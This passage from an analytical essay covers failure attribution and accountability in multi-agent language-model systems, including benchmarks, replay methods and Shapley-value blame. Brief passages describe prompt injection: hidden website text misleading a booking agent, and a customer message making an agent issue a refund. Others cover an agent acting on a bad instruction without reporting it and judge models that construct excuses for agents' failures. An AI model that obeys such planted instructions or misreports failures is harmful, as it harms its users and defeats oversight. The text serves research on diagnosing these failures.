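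A signature identifies a key, not necessarily the agent that was supposed to use it. In Künnemann and colleagues' models, a doctor whose key the adversary has learned counts as corrupted, so a correct verdict can name a doctor who knew nothing about the request. A verdict against the booking agent likewise shows that someone used the logistics firm's key. That may be enough to decide which company pays, but an engineer repairing the agent needs to know whether the agent or an intruder sent the message.

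### What the protocol does not specify

Behavior counts as a deviation only if it violates the protocol's specification. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a shared storage system in which users choose how much space to contribute. PeerReview can expose a user who contributes nothing if the protocol sets a minimum, but not if it allows a contribution of zero.

Budgets, deadlines, permissions and approvals are easy to specify in this way, but "research this supplier carefully" is not. The restaurant owner could require the buyer agent to collect three references and read ten reviews, but an agent that collected them and ignored their contents would comply. Kroll makes a similar point in *Accountability in Computer Systems* about values such as fairness and privacy, which people dispute and which are hard to specify as concretely as engineers need. Kroll still wants the people who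 create and operate such systems to answer for the results. AP2's first intent mandate includes a description of the purchase in ordinary language, so someone still has to judge whether the chairs fit it.

Replaying the language model would not solve this problem. If the model itself is the reference implementation, any choice it makes counts as correct, so a careless choice that the witnesses can reproduce is not a deviation. Replay could, however, reveal that the logistics firm had secretly switched to a cheaper model, if the witnesses can reproduce the original model's outputs exactly. That would help a buyer who relies on the original model's delivery record.

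Signed records also cannot show why an agent made a choice. Suppose a carrier's website contains hidden text telling visiting agents that every other carrier is fully booked, and a booking agent then picks that carrier. A complete log would show the text and the choice, but not whether the text caused the choice. If the protocol has no rule against such text, the carrier has not deviated, and no correct verdict can name it. If the protocol forbids false statements, the judge has to find out whether the other carriers were full, which is the same difficulty as with the weather station.

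Agents that deviate can also hide who influenced whom. One agent may wait for a secret message from another before it misbehaves, which looks to an observer the same as acting alone. Künnemann and colleagues conclude that accountability is impossible if deviating parties can provoke each other through channels that nobody else sees. Their proofs avoid the problem with a common worst-case assumption in protocol analysis, that a single adversary controls all the deviating parties, so none of them has to persuade another. This assumption fits less well when three companies run separate agents and each agent may change its behaviour because of something another wrote.

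## Finding the responsible agent in systems of language models

Every agent can follow the protocol and the chairs may still not arrive. Signed logs record what each agent sent but not which message caused the failure, so someone has to search the trace for the mistake. Researchers call this task failure attribution, and since 2025 they have tried using language models for it.

### The decisive error

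Most of this work uses a definition that came with Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 2025. Exactly one agent acts at each step. Let $Z(\tau)=1$ if run $\tau$ succeeds and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it fails. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run we get if we replace the action at step $t$ with a correct one, keep all earlier steps and let the system continue. Step $t$ is a decisive error if the replacement turns failure into success. A run may contain several decisive errors, so the definition takes the earliest:

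$$t^*=\min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=0 \ \text{ and } \ Z(\tau^{(t)})=1\,\}$$

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step $t^*$. This is the but-for test applied to one step at a time, and it has the same problem when either of two errors alone would have caused the failure.

Suppose the booking agent wrongly reserves a Monday slot, and the payment agent then sends the money to the wrong account, which would have lost any slot. Correcting only the payment doesn't help, because the slot is still on Monday. Whether correcting the booking helps depends on what "let the system continue" means. If we assume that all later steps go right, the chairs arrive, so the booking agent is responsible and the payment agent is not. If the later steps happen as they did, the money still goes to the wrong account, so the run contains no decisive error even though both agents made mistakes. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang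 and colleagues, 2026) instead reruns the agents from the corrected step. The answer may then change between reruns, since a language model that made a mistake once may not repeat it.

Blaming the earliest error also matters when one agent should have caught another's mistake. Suppose the booking agent enters the wrong date, and the payment agent, which is supposed to check the date before paying, misses the mistake. Correcting either step would save the delivery, so the Who&When rule blames only the booking agent, whose error came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would blame the payment agent, because it looks for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. An error that another agent is supposed to catch is still recoverable until that agent misses it. This rule fits forward-looking responsibility, but it assigns no blame to the booking agent. Who&When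 and TraceElephant, the collection of failures from the 2026 paper, can therefore blame different agents for the same run.

### Labels made by people

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems. People designed some of the systems, and an algorithm assembled the rest. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The best methods in the original study, all of which used language models to read the logs, identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

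Some of those misses may come from unreliable labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and doubted the label in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the system had abandoned one plan and tried another, so each attempt had its own errors. In five, two agents had failed together. For example, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53 per cent of the clear cases and 7 per cent of the doubtful ones. The sample is small, but a gap this large suggests that a method could reason well and still score badly.

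Scores have risen since. In ReCast, an open language model reads the failed run, and a small trained network uses the model's activations to rank the steps. Jin and colleagues compared it with other methods, including GPT-5.6 Luna without special training. The last column refers to Who&When Pro, a newer and much larger collection:

| Share of runs in which the method named the labelled step | Who&When, assembled by algorithm | Who&When, designed by hand | Who&When Pro, text |
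|---|---|---|---|
| Always naming the first step | 16% | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the whole log at once | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 32% | 19% | 64% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 91% |

ReCast's 33 per cent is the best result on the hand-designed systems. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) cites a higher published score, 51.6 per cent, for the other part of Who&When. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because only some methods have access to the correct answer to the task.

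Naagarajan and Streif also compare such scores with those of rules that pick a step without reading the run. On the hand-designed systems, the original study's best method found the labelled step in 8.8 per cent of runs, while always naming the last step would have been right in 12 per cent. The best recent methods clearly beat these rules but still miss the labelled step in about half the runs or more.

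### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) took successful runs, replayed each exactly up to some step, injected an error there and let the agents continue. This produced 12,326 failures with known labels, drawn from 26 benchmarks. The original run provides the counterfactual, because it shows that the system could succeed without the error. These labels are much more reliable than an expert's judgement of a long log, but they aren't perfect, since the agents may make another fatal mistake in the new steps after the injection.

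The weakness of planted errors is that they may be recognisable as planted. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that looks at each step without comparing it with the rest of the run. It should therefore not be able to find an error such as declaring a book ready to be placed when an earlier step reported that the book was not there. They tested it on the two systems in the text part of Who&When Pro that record the agents' reasoning. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of one system, which plays text games, and in 95 per cent of 3,276 runs of the other. GPT-4.1 found the error in 59 per cent of the text-game runs. Xu and Gao could not tell whether the classifier had picked up traces of the injection or whether the mistakes were obvious from the wording of the faulty steps.

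The text-game runs contain a second clue to the planted error's location. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agents' recorded reasoning stops at the error, and the reasoning fields in later steps are empty. Xu and Gao trained two small language models on the labels for these runs, and both scored at least 99.7 per cent. Xu and Gao then filled the empty fields with plausible reasoning and left the error in place. The smaller model's accuracy fell by about 98 points and the larger one's by between 31 and 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost 4 and 9 points respectively.

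ReCast's score of 91 per cent may depend partly on such cues. For this test, Jin and colleagues trained it on other runs from Who&When Pro, and more than half of the collection's text runs come from the system on which the word counter scored 95 per cent. Xu and Gao did not test ReCast, so nobody knows how much the cues contributed. ReCast scored much lower on Who&When, where the failures arose naturally, and those scores are a better guide to how it would handle the case of the missing chairs.

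A third collection, AFTraj, contains both kinds of failure, and there Xu and Gao could compare them directly. Their word classifier and GPT-4.1 each found the error in 82 of 163 runs, but not in the same ones:

| Correct answers on AFTraj | Planted errors (108) | Natural failures (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one step at a time | 66% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% |

The kind of task explains part of the difference, since every coding failure in the test was planted. Still, the two methods tie on total score, so a company that compared only those scores would miss that the word classifier does much worse on failures that nobody planted.

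### Failures without a decisive step

Some failed runs contain no step that ruined them. Suppose the booking agent asks two questions about the chairs, reports that a colleague will be in touch, and then stops. The run fails because the agent never booked anything, even though none of its messages made a Friday delivery impossible.

Naagarajan and Streif measured how often agents fail by making a change that puts the goal out of reach. They used τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on airline and retail requests. Success there depends on the final state of a database, so a program can check after each change whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. Of 596 failures by one model, only 66 (11 per cent) contained a change that ruled this out. In the rest, the agent left the job unfinished, and the failure was attributed by convention to the point where it gave up.

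This convention makes the labels easy to guess. On three sets of τ-bench failures, always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time, more often than any method Naagarajan and Streif tried. When they kept only the failures with a verified step, this rule did little better than chance.

This test differs slightly from the Who&When definition. Under that definition, giving up is a decisive error if the agent would have succeeded by carrying on. But correcting that one action in effect means doing the whole remaining job, so the label reveals little about what to repair. The share of failures with a verified step also varies widely. For one model, it was 2 per cent on retail requests and 36 per cent on airline requests. In a later version of the test, it was 87 per cent for GPT-4.1 on telecom requests. A method that must always pick a step will therefore pick a spurious one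 far more often in some settings than in others.

Other runs have too many candidates for the responsible agent. Naagarajan and Streif report that in another collection of 143 annotated traces, 81 per cent contained more than one error, with an average of four.

### Reading a trace and re-running it

Most attribution methods use only the trace. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step by a counterfactual, but its judging model only estimates from the trace whether a correction would have helped, without carrying it out. Other models then criticise its answer.

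Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished trace cannot establish what caused a failure, because the trace does not separate causes from things that merely accompany failure. For example, an earlier study of 150 traces often found missed checks in successful runs too, although they are a natural diagnosis for a failed one.

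Pakhomov and Nijkamp nearly made this mistake with their own data. They studied how agents receive hidden instructions that trick them into unsafe actions. In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9 per cent of the successful ones had arrived in a response from an online service, but the collection's designers had put the instructions there in 84.6 per cent of the tasks. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found an odds ratio of 1.15 (1 would mean no difference), with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore could not show whether service responses were more dangerous than local files.

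The alternative is to return to an earlier point in the run, change something and let the agents continue. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a language model that is given the right answer to the task. The model proposes a small correction at the first step, and the system runs on from there. If the system still fails, the model tries the second step, and so on until a correction works. The step where it works is labelled as the one responsible for the failure. Zhang and colleagues combined these cases with planted errors to get over 2,000 labelled failures, then trained a small model on them to read traces without re-running anything. Without the right answer, this model identified the responsible agent in about 64 per cent of cases on Who&When, and the responsible step in 21 per cent for the hand-designed systems and 37 per cent for the others.

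These scores measure agreement with the experts' doubtful labels, so they don't establish that AgenTracer's own labels are correct. Those labels could be wrong because the correcting model has seen the answer. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the full solution, but even a partial hint at an early step could rescue a run that actually went wrong later, and AgenTracer would then label the early step as the error. Zhang and colleagues also passed the trained model's criticism back to failing systems, whose performance improved by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent.

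DoVer measures repairs instead of agreement with labels. It splits a failed run into its separate attempts, has a language model propose the source of the failure in each, and turns each proposal into an edit of the coordinating agent's plan or instructions. It then restores the run to that point and continues with the edit. Ma and colleagues turned 18 per cent of failures into successes on one set of tasks, 28 per cent on another, and 49 per cent on mathematics problems with a different agent system. They could confirm or refute between 30 and 60 per cent of the proposed explanations. The rest remained undecided, in some cases because an agent could not carry out the edited instruction.

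An edit that repairs a failure helps the developer, but it is weaker evidence about which agent was to blame. If the buyer agent had told the booking agent to phone the carrier and confirm the date, the chairs would have arrived, but that doesn't mean the buyer agent was at fault for not saying so. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failure. A rerun may also succeed by luck, so developers need to compare edited runs with unedited ones started from the same point.

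### Comparing distributions of outcomes

Xia and colleagues object that replay gives unstable answers, because changing one step changes the messages and tool results that follow. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with this by repeating each experiment many times. The system keeps everything before a step, has the same model decide again rather than correcting the step, and lets the run continue. If a run failed and 40 per cent of the reruns from step $k$ also fail, deciding again at step $k$ has lowered the chance of failure by 60 percentage points. Every estimate comes with a confidence interval, which can be wide. If 10 of 20 reruns fail, the interval runs from about 30 to 70 per cent.

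Deciding again at an early step also means deciding again at every later step, so a harmless greeting at the start of the run will seem to matter if the booking agent picks the punctual carrier the second time. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment. In one of Shah's examples, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent decides to obey, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The point of commitment is the decision to obey, because the agent is only carrying it out when it calls the refund tool.

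Single steps cannot capture mistakes that matter only in combination, so Shah also estimates Shapley values. The "players" are now steps, and the value of a group of steps is the chance of failure when those actions stay as they were and the agents make all the other decisions again. Suppose the booking agent and the payment agent each made a mistake, and each would make it again with probability 0.3. If the delivery fails only when both go wrong, the chance of failure is $0.3^2=0.09$ when both decide again, 0.3 when one does, and 1 when neither does. Each agent's share is then

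$$\tfrac12(0.3-0.09)+\tfrac12(1-0.3)=0.455$$

and the two shares add up to 0.91, the total drop in the chance of failure. Looking at single steps would give 0.91 for the booking agent and 0.7 for the payment agent, which counts much of the effect twice.

The rules can be compared on the two kinds of failure from the delivery example. In both, the booking agent acts first.

| Rule | Either mistake alone loses the delivery | Only both mistakes together lose it |
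|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error, later steps assumed correct | Booking agent | Booking agent |
| Earliest decisive error, later steps as they were | Nobody | Booking agent |
| Chen and colleagues' point where failure becomes inevitable | Booking agent | Payment agent |
| Shah's point of commitment | Booking agent | Payment agent |
| Shapley values | 0.245 each | 0.455 each |

Only the Shapley values assign responsibility to both agents in both cases. Every other rule assigns it to one agent or neither, and which agent depends on the order of events as much as on the mistakes.

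Having an agent decide again can miss a mistake that the agent makes every time. A booking agent that always takes the cheapest slot will take the Monday slot in every rerun, so the step shows no effect and the rule doesn't identify the habit that the logistics firm ought to correct. Shah's system also lets an investigator force a different action, which would expose the habit, but someone has to suspect it first.

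Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with a known cause. In a three-step model where two steps had to fail together, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, close to the exact values of 0.455, 0.455 and 0. This confirms that the calculations work. Nobody has yet tested how well the method finds causes in real runs, where the answer is not known in advance.

### Does the restored run behave like the original?

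Every method that re-runs a system assumes that the restored system would have continued like the original if nobody had changed anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved the environment's state at 24 points, restored each copy, and continued with a fixed script of correct actions so that no language model could add variation. They used digital fingerprints to confirm that the restored copies were identical to the saved states.

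The restored runs nevertheless differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. They would have differed about as often if the random events had been unrelated. A program takes its "random" numbers from a long fixed sequence, and the saved copy did not record how far along the sequence the live run had got, so the restored runs had different tool failures. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored this position, all 24 runs matched.

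Two obvious safety checks would have missed the problem. The first compares restored copies with one another, and all five agreed in all 24 states because they started from the same wrong position. The second compares the final scores with the live run's, and these matched every time because the script retried any tool that failed.

The matching scores limit the conclusions that can be drawn from the experiment. DoVer and Causal Agent Replay compare outcomes, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change what a language model does. They plausibly would. For example, a booking agent that gets an error from one carrier's website may turn to another carrier instead of trying again.

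Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every claim of the form "the agent failed because of X" to come with a replay certificate, which measures how often runs that are restored but not edited match the original. The runs must match step by step to support a claim about exactly what would have happened in a particular run, but matching frequencies over many runs are enough for a claim about how often the agent fails. They found no such measurement for any of the replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer, Causal Agent Replay and the pipeline that produced Who&When Pro. Shah's system is designed to report how often a replayed action matches the recorded one, but the paper gives no figure.

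### Outside the laboratory

An engineer repairing a system can tolerate many errors in a method for finding the faulty step, because checking five steps is much quicker than reading a whole log. On one part of TraceElephant, ReCast's top-ranked step was the labelled one in only 36 per cent of failures, but its top five included the labelled step in 78 per cent. A restaurant owner who wants to recover money from one of three companies needs a single answer that the other side will accept, and has less information to support it.

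Someone also has to notice that a run failed. Some failures are obvious, but an agent that leaves a job unfinished often ends with a polite message. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares a model's internal activations with those from successful runs. At a setting that wrongly flags 10 per cent of successful runs, three out of four alerts would be false if 5 per cent of runs fail, and 94 out of 100 would be false if 1 per cent fail.

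Traces are usually incomplete. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures, recording both what the agents received and what they wrote, and tested the same methods with parts of the record removed. With full traces, the best method that only read them named the right agent in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Letting the method re-run the system raised its step score only from 30 to 33 per cent, so missing records reduced accuracy far more than the lack of replay did. The Who&When logs contain only outputs, and Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21 per cent of the failures cannot be reliably attributed from them. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) examines the same question by giving a model different amounts of evidence about the same run.

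Even these tests rely on a single record of the whole run, but the trace of the failed delivery is split among several companies. Tamper-evident logs would keep the logistics firm from altering its part undetected, but would not force the firm to share it.

Replay is harder still across company boundaries. The owner can re-run the buyer agent with different messages, which could show that it would have chosen another firm if the booking agent had admitted that Friday was uncertain. But the owner needs the logistics firm's software to find out whether the booking agent would have taken the Friday slot after a clearer request. Reruns must also avoid ordering another forty chairs, so someone has to simulate the payment service and the carriers. The simulation has to include replies to requests that no agent made on the day, such as whether a different carrier had a van free. Shah uses simulated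 tools and does not address real ones with side effects.

The language model may no longer be available. Many agents use models that another company hosts, and Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers to identical input even at their least random setting, because the provider processes requests in batches of varying size. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept that exact replay may then be impossible. Comparing how often each outcome occurs across reruns still works, but only with the same model. If the supplier has updated it since the original run, the reruns measure the new version's behavior. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the old version, and Shah found that a local model replays exactly with a fixed seed and one request at a time.

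The last difficulty is choosing who attributes the fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* examines models that decide whether a programming task failed because of the agent or because the task was defective. Human judges agreed closely on this (0.929 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the best model, which could run code and tests, came near them at 0.833. Weaker models tended to blame the task for the agent's own failures and construct plausible defences of the agent. This bias appeared without any conflict of interest. A logistics firm that picks the judging model, writes its instructions and decides how many reruns to do can benefit from each choice, and it could try several set-ups and present the one that blames the late payment.

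Asking several models is only a partial safeguard. Xia and colleagues combined the votes of several evaluators, weighted by confidence, but the combined answer was still poor until they used the evaluators' criticism to retrain the judge. Models with similar training may also make the same mistakes. Before the first order, the companies could agree on the judging model, its instructions and the number of reruns, and arrange for an outsider to run the procedure. The restaurant owner would still need the logistics firm to supply the booking agent's inputs and a working copy of the agent as it was on Tuesday.
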